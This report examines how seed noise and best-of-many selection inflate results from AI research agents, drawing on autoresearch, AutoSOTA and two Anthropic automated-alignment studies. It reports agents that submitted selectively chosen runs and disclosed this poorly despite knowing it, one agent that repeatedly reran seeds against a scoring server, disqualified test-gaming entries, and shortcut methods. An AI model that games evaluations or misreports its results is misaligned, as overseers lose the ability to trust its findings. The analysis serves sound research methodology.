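The studies of reasoning and coding agents found several points of variation from randomness in answering alone. Retraining can add much more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to teach language models to reason in Greek. Accuracy on a 1,000-question Greek test hardly improved, so they spent several weeks building five more training sets to try to raise it. Eventually they trained one setup, based on a Qwen model with about 35 billion weights, with three seeds. The seed changed the initial values of the weights LoRA adds and the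 order of the training data. They used greedy decoding, so the model's answers involved no random draws.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The gap between the best and worst run was 7.7 points, larger than any effect of data or training recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. They kept one result, a 6.9-point shift in accuracy from a second phase of training, because it came from 15 separately trained models rather than a single pair.

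Two of the three seeds agree almost exactly, so the result may reflect an occasional training failure more than routine variation between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three goes wrong, but three runs are far too few to estimate such a rate. They estimate the standard deviation at 4.4 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They measured it on one model family and acknowledge that applying it to the others is an assumption.

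Other properties of the same three models varied little. All three reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. The noise floor therefore depends on the measurement, even for the same models.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found even larger swings. They fine-tuned an agent that operates websites by looking at the screen, aiming to correct specific mistakes such as failing to click a filter for remote jobs. An earlier draft of their paper reported that the agent had learned this click in 0 of 14 cases and concluded that training could not fix the problem. The zero turned out to be an unlucky run: when they repeated the training with five seeds, the agent made the right click in 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 percent of test situations.

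To find the source of the variation, researchers collected three separate batches of training data and trained eight models on each, with different seeds. For the job-filter mistake, the choice of batch accounted for 48 percent of the variance and the seed for about 10 percent. Testing the same model again gave the same score. Much of the rest was variation between runs that neither the batch nor the seed explained, and retraining one identical setup gave scores of 5 percent and then 86 percent. An agent that varied the seed but kept one batch of data would have missed the largest source of variance, which is consistent with what Bouthillier and colleagues found for older models.

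Sahu and Pandey then estimated how this variation could affect published results, using a 7.7-point gain that another group had reported for agents operating Android phones. They assumed that single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 30 points, as in their own least stable cases. Under that assumption, comparing one run of each method would favor the wrong method 33 to 44 percent of the time.

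The calculation is sound, but its result depends almost entirely on the 30-point spread borrowed from Sahu and Pandey. That spread is in the share of situations where an agent took one particular corrective action, whereas the Android result counts completed tasks. If the Android scores varied as little as the coding scores of Shen and colleagues, a true gain of 7.7 points would almost never appear as a loss. Unless somebody repeats the runs, readers can't tell whether the published comparison is nearly meaningless or fairly reliable.

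### Lucky scores and better networks

To test whether a network with a higher test score is a better network, Jordan trained a small CIFAR-10 image classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. At the longest, accuracy averaged 94.42 percent with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and some pairs of seeds differed by more than a point.

Jordan then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produce better networks, those that do well on one half should also do well on the other. But the top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best network on the first half was below average on the second.

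The explanation is that the networks made nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2 percent of them recognized one difficult image and 60.7 percent recognized another. If the two successes were unrelated, 21.97 percent should recognize both, and the actual figure was 21.83. Each network behaves as if it tossed a weighted coin for every hard image, and a high score mostly means that more of the coins landed well. Jordan used this to split the variance of the test score into two parts, approximately

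σ²(test score) ≈ σ²(true accuracy) + (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where true accuracy means accuracy on an endless supply of similar images, n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of networks that get image *i* wrong. The last term is the coin-tossing formula from above. For the longest training it predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. That leaves only about 0.033 points for real differences between networks.

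Anyone who deploys such a network has little reason to worry about having used an unlucky seed, because over many new images it will do about as well as a lucky one.

Suppose an agent compares two equally good methods with one run each. If each test score has a standard deviation of 0.15 points across seeds, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.21, and one method will appear to win by more than that in roughly a third of such comparisons. If the agent reports the winner as the better method, it will mislead readers who hope to use that method, because Jordan's result implies that the gap would mostly vanish on new images. A larger test set would help by reducing the variation that comes from having a limited number of test images. With twenty times as many images, a true gap of 0.2 points would be fairly easy to see even with one run per method.

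Jordan also found cases where the seed does change the network's quality. After short training, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.56 points in test-set accuracy and an estimated 0.52 in true accuracy, so almost all of the variation came from real differences between the networks. The same was true of BERT-large, an older language model known to be unstable in fine-tuning, where the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points. Differences between seeds also grew when the test images were of a different type from the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs.

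In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, each model's weights stayed the same across evaluation seeds, so differences in score between seeds can't reflect a better or worse model. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) retrained a small Qwen model with three seeds, and the differences between the resulting scores also look largely like luck. The seed with the lowest score on AIME 2024 (46.2 percent, against 51.2 and 50.4) had the highest on AIME 2026. Averaged over four competitions, the three models were only about two points apart.

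The Greek result looks different. If errors were independent, accuracy near 75 percent on 1,000 questions would have a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. That bound is only approximate for this test, which combines several sub-scores, but even the low end of the interval that Kirouane and Petrocheilos give is above it. Users would also notice the defect in a model that omits the requested final line in 41 percent of its answers, or in an agent that makes the right click 5 percent of the time when one that differs only in its seed does so 86 percent of the time. Research agents often train small models briefly on little data to save money, and Jordan's reassurance is weakest under those conditions.

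### Typical spread and typical gains

Scores vary least between seeds when they average over a large amount of text. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports two small language models, each trained with five seeds. Their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was between 5 and 6.3 on ordinary text, with standard deviations mostly between 0.01 and 0.03. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation rose to 0.17 for one of the models. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) compares designs for tiny Greek and English models using perplexity, which is calculated from the loss and is better when lower. The best design beat the runner-up by 1.4 on Greek text, far more than the variation between seeds, while two other designs differed by only 0.15, which is within that variation. The paper labels designs run with a single seed "exploratory screens", and other write-ups could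 use the same label.

Results from RL on language models vary much more between seeds. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), many published RL results are gains of about 2 points, and its calculation of how many seeds are needed to detect such a gain implies a standard deviation of about 5 points across seeds. It also warns that the variation between test questions within one run, or between successive training steps, does not show how much a second run's result would differ from the first.

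The table lists standard deviations across single runs, in percentage points unless marked otherwise. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large.

| Type of experiment | What differed between runs | Standard deviation | Gain reported or treated as meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tiny language models (*Does the Mixer Matter?*) | Training seed | 0.03–0.30 (perplexity) | 1.4 between the two best designs, in Greek (perplexity) |
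| Classifying CIFAR-10 images (Picard; Jordan) | Training seed | 0.15–0.23 | Usually under 1 between the two leading methods |
| Fine-tuning on ImageNet (Picard) | Training seed | about 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Coding agents on SWE-bench Verified (Shen and colleagues) | Seed, three per condition | 1.2 (median) | 1–3 |
| Small reasoning models on AIME 2024 (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | Evaluation seed | 3.3–7.7 | 10–15 in the OpenRS report |
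| LoRA fine-tuning for Greek (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | Training seed | 4.4 (three runs) | Up to 6.9 |
| RL on language models (*What Broke & Why*) | Independent runs | about 5 | 2 |
| Correcting a website agent, least stable cases (Sahu and Pandey) | Training run | about 30 | 7.7–20 in related work |

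## How keep-or-discard experiment loops select lucky runs

Those standard deviations describe runs that nobody selected by score, but research agents usually do select by score. In the most common design, the agent changes the code, trains once, and keeps the change if the score beats the best so far. Otherwise it reverts the code and tries something else. The agent never measures a kept version a second time, even though the next version has to beat its score.

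People work this way too. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote nanochat, a program for training small language models. In its guide, he says he likes to change something, retrain a 12-layer model and see if it helped. But an agent can go through the loop hundreds of times in two days, and the more runs it chooses from, the luckier the best one tends to be. A score reported because it was the best of many is therefore biased upward, which is called a selection effect.

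### A hundred changes that do nothing

Suppose an agent runs a baseline and then tries 100 changes, none of which affects the model's quality. The 101 scores are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The agent keeps change number k only if its score is the highest of the k + 1 scores so far. All of them come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the probability is 1/(k + 1). That makes 1/2 for the first change, 1/3 for the second and 1/101 for the last. The average number of kept changes is the sum of these probabilities:

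1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 = H₁₀₁ − 1 ≈ 4.2

Here H₁₀₁ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/101, which is about 5.2. The count has a standard deviation of about 1.9 across loops. These results don't depend on the size or shape of the noise, as long as ties are rare.

The height of the best score does depend on the shape, so assume a bell curve. Let Φ(t) be the probability that one run scores less than t standard deviations above μ. All 101 runs do so with probability Φ(t)¹⁰¹, which reaches one half at t ≈ 2.47. This is the median lead of the best run. The average is slightly higher, because the best run is occasionally very lucky:

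average lead = σ × ∫ t × 101 φ(t) Φ(t)¹⁰⁰ dt ≈ 2.5σ

where φ is the density of the bell curve. For the coding agents that Shen and colleagues tested, with a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points, that would be an apparent gain of 3 points, as large as the better improvements in that field. The agent's log would contain about four successes, each with a higher score than the last, and every number in it would be real.

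| Useless changes tried | Changes kept, on average | Lead of the best score over the true mean, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.6σ |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.5σ |
| 700 | 6.1 | 3.1σ |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 3.9σ |

As the loop runs, the agent tends to shift from keeping useless changes to discarding useful ones. A change with a true gain of 1σ beats a single baseline run about 76 percent of the time. After the agent has tried 100 useless changes, the score to beat is already about 2.5σ too high, and the same change beats it less than one time in ten.

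### Running the winner again

If the agent trains the winning version again with fresh seeds, the new scores come from the same distribution as all the others and average μ. The lead of 2.5σ disappears, apart from noise of σ/√m in the average of m new runs. The original score has to be left out of that average, because including it with four new runs would still make the result about 0.5σ too high. The baseline needs new runs as well, because its only score may have been unlucky. With five new runs of each version, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.63σ, so a real lead of 2.5σ would be easy to detect.

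Most real loops contain some useful changes. Suppose the true effects of an agent's ideas follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and the agent tests each idea once against a baseline whose average it knows well. A change that scores D above the baseline then has an expected true effect of

D × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the ideas' true effects vary as much as the results of repeated runs do (τ = σ), half of the apparent gain is luck. When the agent has only small adjustments left to try, τ is small and most of the gain is luck.

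*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports retests of small coding agents. Three altered versions of an agent that had led their first rounds of tests were run on new tasks, where their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points. The 4.10-point gain is large compared with the variation between runs, but it did not pass a test across software repositories, and the paper does not call it an improvement. The paper concludes that the leader of such a round is "ahead by selection" and that 96 runs per version are too few to rank the versions.

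A larger test can partly replace fresh seeds. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) includes notes on an agent that was fine-tuning a model for IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. On 50 test prompts, the fine-tuned model scored 0.52, against 0.473 for the model before any training. The standard error with 50 prompts was 0.07, so a lead of about 0.05 was very weak evidence of improvement. The agent switched to all 541 prompts, which cut the standard error to 0.021, and found that its fine-tuning was making the model worse. According to the notes, this switch was the most important decision of the run.

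Neither remedy helps if the agent has adapted its code to peculiarities of the data. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) had coding agents improve a program using data from 2006, then scored the improved versions on other 2006 data and on data from 2007. Over 446 runs that followed the rules, the average gain was 0.0280 on the other 2006 data and 0.0092 on the 2007 data. The starting program did not do worse on the 2007 data, so the smaller gain wasn't just due to a harder test. The advantage of taking the best of three attempts instead of one shrank proportionally more, from 0.0081 to 0.0022. Scoring more seeds on 2006 data would have confirmed the larger figures.

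### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small public version of the loop. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes the setup. A human writes a page of instructions on what to explore. The agent may edit only the file that defines the model and its training, and cannot change the file that prepares the data and computes the score. Each run lasts exactly five minutes, which allows about a hundred overnight. The score is validation bits per byte, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. VentureBeat reported that in one overnight session the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

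In a discussion that simonpure started on the forum Hacker News, a commenter soon pointed out that the last "Kept Improvement" in Karpathy's progress plot was labeled "random seed 42 -> 137".

Changing the seed cannot improve a training method, because a method's quality is its average over seeds. The loop still kept the switch to seed 137, which shows that it can accept a change with no real effect. It would also have kept any other change that gave the same gain, and a reader can't tell from the plot alone which gains were real. Every later idea would then have had to beat seed 137's lucky score.

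Luck is a poor explanation for the session's overall gain, though. If none of the changes had any effect, 126 experiments would typically produce a gain of 0.0282 only if single runs varied with a standard deviation of about 0.011. Karpathy pays attention to a gap of just 0.0005 when he compares larger models on the same measure.

The number of kept changes is also evidence against pure luck. Two of Karpathy's plots, reproduced by Garry's List, show 15 kept changes in 83 experiments and 29 in 276. If every change were useless, the expected numbers would be 4.0 and 5.2. The observed counts rule out a loop in which nothing worked, but they don't show how many of the kept changes did. Subtracting 4 from 15 doesn't give that number, because real gains make it easier for useless changes to be kept. Each large real gain sets a new score to beat that lucky runs have not yet inflated. Three such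 gains, evenly spaced among 100 changes, would raise the expected number of lucky ones from about 4 to about 11.

Fortune (2026) reported that other critics saw autoresearch as little more than AutoML, the automated search for good model designs and settings that large companies have used for years. On Hacker News, Karpathy answered that an agent can rewrite the code in any way, use each result to choose the next experiment, and work without a human in the loop. These abilities are reasons to expect better ideas from an agent, but they don't change the selection effect, which arises whenever someone picks the best of many noisy scores, no matter who or what proposed the candidates.

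### The test on a larger model

The best evidence that autoresearch found real improvements comes from a model the agent had not tuned. Karpathy let a private version of the system tune a 12-layer nanochat model for about two days. According to Fortune, it ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model and measured how long it had to train to match GPT-2. The time fell 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

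nanochat's *Leaderboard*, where Karpathy documents these records, contains enough detail to check this result against noise. The target is GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests. Before the agent's changes, Karpathy had trained the 24-layer model seven times with identical settings, and the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with an average of 0.2571. Three of the seven runs missed the target, so a single run could easily have given the wrong answer. With the agent's changes he trained it five times and the average was 0.2690. If the new runs varied as much as the old ones, the difference between the averages is about four times its standard error.

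The new runs also used about 8 percent less training data, which accounts for most of the time saved. Judging by the CORE score, Karpathy could have cut the data a little further, but he didn't because the bits-per-byte score had improved only slightly, from 0.71854 to 0.71808.

This is a held-out test, because the 24-layer model was not used to find the changes. If all 20 changes had only looked good because of lucky seeds on the 12-layer model, they would not have improved the 24-layer model.

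The test has limits. Karpathy tested the changes together, so a few strong ones could have produced the improvement while several others did nothing. The repeated runs all read the data in the same order, which he notes is one of the unlucky ones, and they differed only because training on his hardware is slightly unpredictable. adlrocha, who quotes Karpathy as saying "These things are fragile," reports that some gains from one autoresearch session failed to reappear in the next.

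Not every setting carries over so easily. A month before, Karpathy had found that a batch size tuned on the 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer one, which did better with twice as much data per training step. nanochat now calculates the batch size from the depth. The agent's largest single gain in the session that adlrocha describes came from halving the batch size, so copying that change to a larger model without a new test would be particularly risky.

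### Shrinking gains in the AutoSOTA logs

Autoresearch is one project, and its most convincing result is a single bundle of changes. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) studied a broader set of loops, using the public logs of a system called AutoSOTA. In each task, an agent starts from the code behind a leading machine-learning paper and tries to raise the paper's main score. The share of changes that helped fell from 70 percent in the first two iterations to 43 percent from the sixth onward. The average gain of the successful changes fell from 3.6 to 0.3 percent.

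A change counts as successful here if it beats the current best by any margin, so luck alone would produce a similar but much weaker pattern. If every change were useless, the agent would still keep about 42 percent of first and second changes and 14 percent of sixth changes. The average gain of a kept change would shrink by about 40 percent between those points, but in the logs it shrank by more than 90 percent. The more natural explanation is that the agents found the big improvements first and had only small ones left.

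The late gains are the doubtful ones. For an image classifier with 90 percent accuracy, a relative gain of 0.3 percent is 0.27 points. Picard found that the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so one run isn't enough to distinguish a gain of that size from seed noise. The noise will differ between AutoSOTA's tasks, so this comparison only illustrates the scale and doesn't show that the late gains are false.

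Another result from Ji and Ding suggests that many of these gains are real. They gave language models pairs of proposed changes, one that had worked and one that hadn't, and asked which was better. Once a loop had accumulated at least three successes, the models were right in only 56.9 percent of the cases where they gave a consistent answer, barely better than guessing. When they also saw the results of a few similar earlier attempts, accuracy rose to 83.5 percent. If the late outcomes were mostly noise, those results wouldn't have helped so much, so most of the outcomes must have had a cause that the records helped to reveal.

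Ji and Ding then built a loop that proposes several changes, predicts which is best and runs only that one. They compared it with the ordinary loop by repeating each entire 100-experiment loop with five seeds. On nanochat, the ordinary loop improved the score by 7.1 percent on average and theirs by 10.7 percent. They measured each loop by its best score so far, so the selection effect inflates both numbers. It should inflate them about equally, because both loops made the same number of runs.

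The repeated loops also show that chance still has a large effect on the result after 100 experiments. On a forecasting task, four of five runs of the ordinary loop reduced the error by 31 to 45 percent, and the fifth reduced it by 59.9 percent. An agent that had run only the fifth would have reported that the search method was much more effective than it is on average.

### Building on the winner and reporting it

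The keep-or-discard rule at least makes an agent compare each score with the best so far. Agents that are free to judge their own results often don't make this comparison. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined existing logs from 310 experiments on speeding up the training of a small language model and 150 on improving a hardware design. Of the results that agents read as improvements in the training task, only 16 percent beat the run's best score so far, but later experiments built on 91 percent. In the hardware task, 29 percent beat the best score and later experiments built on 52 percent.

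A strict loop would have reverted most of those changes. It would also have kept some that the agents dismissed, since 20 percent of the hardware results that agents read as no improvement beat the best so far. These misreadings are separate from the selection effect and add to it, because a score that sets a new record in the log may still be due to luck.

The damage to the write-up depends on what the agent reports at the end. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) presents InnovationEval, the Epoch AI test in which agents tried to match a human training method. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, according to a shorter summary of the study (Owen and Bye, 2026).

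Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents' papers disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although the transcripts show that the agents were aware of it. After the evaluators removed the selection that the rules did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Picking the best run separately for each dataset inflates scores more than picking one run for all of them. Suppose an agent trains ten equally good models and tests each on four datasets, where scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently on each dataset. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the agent picks the model with the highest average over the four datasets, chance inflates that average by about 1.5 points, because averaging over four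 datasets halves the noise. If it takes the best score on each dataset from any model, the inflation is 3.1 points. The reported scores then usually come from more than one model, so a reader who trained or downloaded any one of the ten could not expect to reproduce them all.

Readers who know the noise level can work out the 3.1 points if a paper discloses the ten runs. Without that disclosure, they couldn't distinguish the reported result from a single run that scored 3 points higher on every dataset.

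## Whether agents' findings hold on new datasets and larger models

Repeating an experiment with new seeds can reveal that a result was luck, but not that a method works only because of a peculiarity of its dataset, since every seed uses the same data. In one Anthropic study, an agent had to train a model to judge whether answers to math problems were correct. The agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and had the model choose it every time. That method scores well with any seed but fails on problems where the most common answer is wrong.

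Testing a method at only one model size can mislead in the same way. Suppose a method works only if the model can already roughly tell good answers from bad ones. A model with 4 billion weights has about the same ability to do this whatever the seed, so running more seeds won't reveal that the method depends on that ability.

To find out whether an agent's finding holds more generally, someone has to test the method on data and models that weren't used to find it. Researchers at Anthropic did this in two studies in 2026, with mixed results in April and better ones in August.

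### Nine agents and one chat dataset

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. The aim is to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, some of which are wrong. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In this study, the weak model had half a billion weights and the strong model had 4 billion. The strong model had to learn which of two chat replies was better.

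The measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), places the student between its teacher and the best it could do:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the same student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 75 percent has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total, for about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, and they shared results and code as they worked. A second team without assigned directions soon settled on a few similar ideas and recovered less of the gap.

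The 0.97 was measured on unseen examples, since the test questions were separate from the training data and some came from different collections. But the agents could send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between models. In the extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the best-scoring one to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

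This is probably worse than picking the best seed once. A model trained on a lucky model's answers will tend to copy them, including those that fit the test by chance, so luck can build up over generations. Wen and colleagues don't report how much the practice added to any score. In Anthropic's shorter account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers say they detected and disqualified entries that gamed the tests. They give shortcuts on math and code as examples and don't mention seeds.

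Some of the 0.97 may therefore be luck, though surely not most of it. Another of the agents' ideas scored 0.93 by combining the predictions of 16 models trained with different seeds, so a single lucky run is much less likely to explain that score.

### Math, code and a production model

Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging whether solutions to math and programming problems were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and the code score was about twice that of the human-tuned methods. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made results on code worse.

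The 0.94 on math is the best evidence that the agents had found a real effect, because luck on chat questions would not carry over. But the same method recovered only half as much of the gap on code. Testing only on chat and math would have produced two excellent results without revealing the drop.

Wen and colleagues' explanation for the second idea is that it relies heavily on the strong model's own judgments before any training, and those are much weaker on code than on math. Before claiming that the method is general, an agent could check this with little compute by testing the untrained model on a few new tasks.

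The new data also have to differ in a way that makes shortcuts fail. The math and code tasks each came with a second test set of harder or unfamiliar problems, intended to catch methods that had merely adapted to the training data. Wen and colleagues found that shortcuts often passed this test too. For example, if the most frequent answer is usually right on both ordinary and competition problems, a method that simply picks that answer will score well on both. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

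The last test tried a method for correcting the weak teacher's labels on Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's production training system. First, the untrained strong model compares the two replies under several wordings of the question and in both orders, and its preferences are the first guess at the right label. A statistical model then estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each kind of example. The method uses Bayes' rule to combine the guess and this estimate into corrected labels. The student trains on these labels, its predictions help correct them again, and the process repeats.

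On production data the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise floor. Wen and colleagues traced the problem to the first step, where the untrained model had only weak preferences between the replies, so the method had little to correct the labels with. They suspect they prompted the model poorly, because they tried only a forced choice between the letters A and B and never let it reason first.

Anthropic's shorter account describes the idea tested in production as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on chat, well below the best. If the technical report is right, nobody has reported a production test of the idea that scored 0.97.

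The production result is narrow evidence. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so the failure can't be blamed on size alone, and a gain within the noise does not prove that the method has no effect. Still, Wen and colleagues conclude more broadly from all their transfer tests that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the datasets and models they were found on.

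Good ideas can also fail on small models. In this study, research directions that used reinforcement learning or taught the model through examples in the prompt mostly failed. Wen and colleagues think the models were too weak for these methods, and that the methods might work on more capable models. An agent that reported "reinforcement learning does not help here" after such a failure would be overgeneralizing from one model size, just as it would be if it made a general claim from a success.

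### Ten alignment failures, several benchmarks each

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents test their ideas on several datasets during the search, as Anthropic had suggested. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

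For each kind of behavior, the agents' score combined three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the share of the gap that a method closed was

closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it fell to zero if the model failed to improve on even one benchmark. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, though its ordinary average would be 60 percent. The agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions. Another benchmark stayed hidden from them throughout.

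The winning methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For all ten behaviors, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to larger models and again found improvements. They also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behavior over several conversational turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. For deception, they repeated the whole search. One search closed 82 percent of the gap, and Anthropic reports an average of 85 percent over several searches.

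These tests are much broader than those in most agent-written papers, but "models up to 4.7 times larger" describes only the largest increase in size. According to Chen and colleagues' figures for each behavior, six of the ten larger models were at most twice the size of the original, and none had more than 14 billion weights. Four belonged to a different model family, which makes those tests more demanding than a change in size alone.

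The hidden benchmarks also varied in how much they differed from the tests the agents were working on. The hidden test for prompt injection had the model use software tools, which none of the agents' tests did. The one for power seeking used different games from the same collection of text adventures, so success on it is weaker evidence that the method changed the behavior in general.

Beating the untrained model shows that a method does some good, but not that the agents' ranking of methods holds elsewhere. Chen and colleagues used Petri, which scores behavior from 1 (safest) to 10, to audit four deception methods from different parts of the benchmark ranking. The untrained model scored 7.5, a middle-ranked method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The winners thus did little or no better in the audit than the middle-ranked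 methods.

Selection bias could explain part of this, because the winner was chosen for having the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that bias. They don't settle why the audit scores level off, because they tested only four methods for each of two behaviors.

The claim in Anthropic's summary that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities" goes beyond the evidence. The researchers rejected any method that caused a statistically significant drop on tests of knowledge, math or following instructions. But with 200 to 300 questions per test, this check could only catch drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

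If training had no effect on this ability, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The ten comparisons aren't fully independent, because they use the same prompts and some share a model, but a real loss is a more likely explanation than chance. The technical report makes the more careful claim that the check rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss.

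### What the second study did differently

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data the agents optimized on | One chat dataset | Three to five benchmarks per behavior |
| What they submitted for scoring | Predictions, without limit | Trained models |
| Rerunning to get a luckier score | At least one agent did so repeatedly | Against the rules; a monitor found 26 attempts |
| Most demanding change of model | 4 billion weights to Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 billion to 14 billion weights |
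| Comparison on new tasks | Human-tuned methods | The untrained model |

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the first difference directly. They had a team of agents work on prompt injection with a single target benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one, but the training did harm on the other, widening the gap by 11.9 percent. Scored on all three benchmarks, the method would have had an arithmetic mean of 20 percent but a geometric mean of zero.

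Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark. A typical agent's best method closed 69, 24 and 79 percent of the gap on the three benchmarks. They then tried each team's winning method on three measures that the team had not optimized, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. For each method, one measure rose and two fell.

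This is strong evidence that the number of benchmarks matters. The main study used the same model for jailbreaks and scored about as many methods as each of these teams, and its top method improved on the hidden benchmark. The extra benchmarks made it harder for a narrow trick to win.

One such trick is to refuse more often, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests. Chen and colleagues rejected models that refused too many harmless requests, including one that answered only 6 percent of them. On one benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 80 percent of the gap on average, compared with 29 percent for the accepted ones. Even without the rejected methods, the winning methods did not carry over to other benchmarks, so the agents must have found subtler ways to fit a single test.

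No comparable experiment isolates the effects of the other differences. The restrictions on submissions probably helped in August, since only one lucky rerun got into the top three of any ranking and none became a reported method. But the August tests were also easier in one respect, because Claude Sonnet 4, whose size Anthropic hasn't published, is almost certainly far more than 4.7 times as large as the April student.

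The August study included a production-scale model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data that closed 65 percent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agent tried more than 50 solutions on the large model itself, so this result does not show whether findings transfer from smaller models. Where the budget allows, searching directly on the large model avoids having to rely on a small-model result holding.

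### Training choices that changed sign

Both Anthropic studies tested complete methods. Agents also make many small decisions about training settings, and they can carry these over to a new model without noticing. In Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, a single agent spent about ten weeks designing an image classifier, running roughly 100 experiments in a keep-or-discard loop. It started with a model of about 5.8 million weights on CIFAR-10, moved to 22 million weights on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object instead of 10, and ended on the much larger ImageNet.

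Mixup, label smoothing and drop path helped in one of the first two stages and hurt in the other. Mixup blends pairs of training images, label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less certain of each label, and drop path skips random parts of the network during training. All three settings make it harder for a network to memorize its training data.

| Setting | Effect of using it on CIFAR-10 | Effect of using it on CIFAR-100 | Total swing |
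|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | −0.68 points | +0.77 points | 1.45 |
| Label smoothing | −0.13 | +0.30 | 0.43 |
| Drop path | −0.46 | +0.60 | 1.06 |

The reversals make sense. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class, and the second model was almost four times as large as the first. That model could memorize more easily, so measures to prevent memorizing were more useful. Safdar and Saadeldin offer similar explanations for each setting.

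However, they don't report repeating any of these comparisons with more seeds. They say they had no budget to replicate every accepted change and that the variation between runs is unknown. As a rough guide, suppose each run varied as much as Picard's small CIFAR-10 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Each swing depends on four runs, so its standard deviation from chance alone would be about 0.46 points. The Mixup swing is about three times that size, and the drop-path swing is a little over twice. The label-smoothing swing is slightly smaller than one standard deviation, so it could easily be noise.

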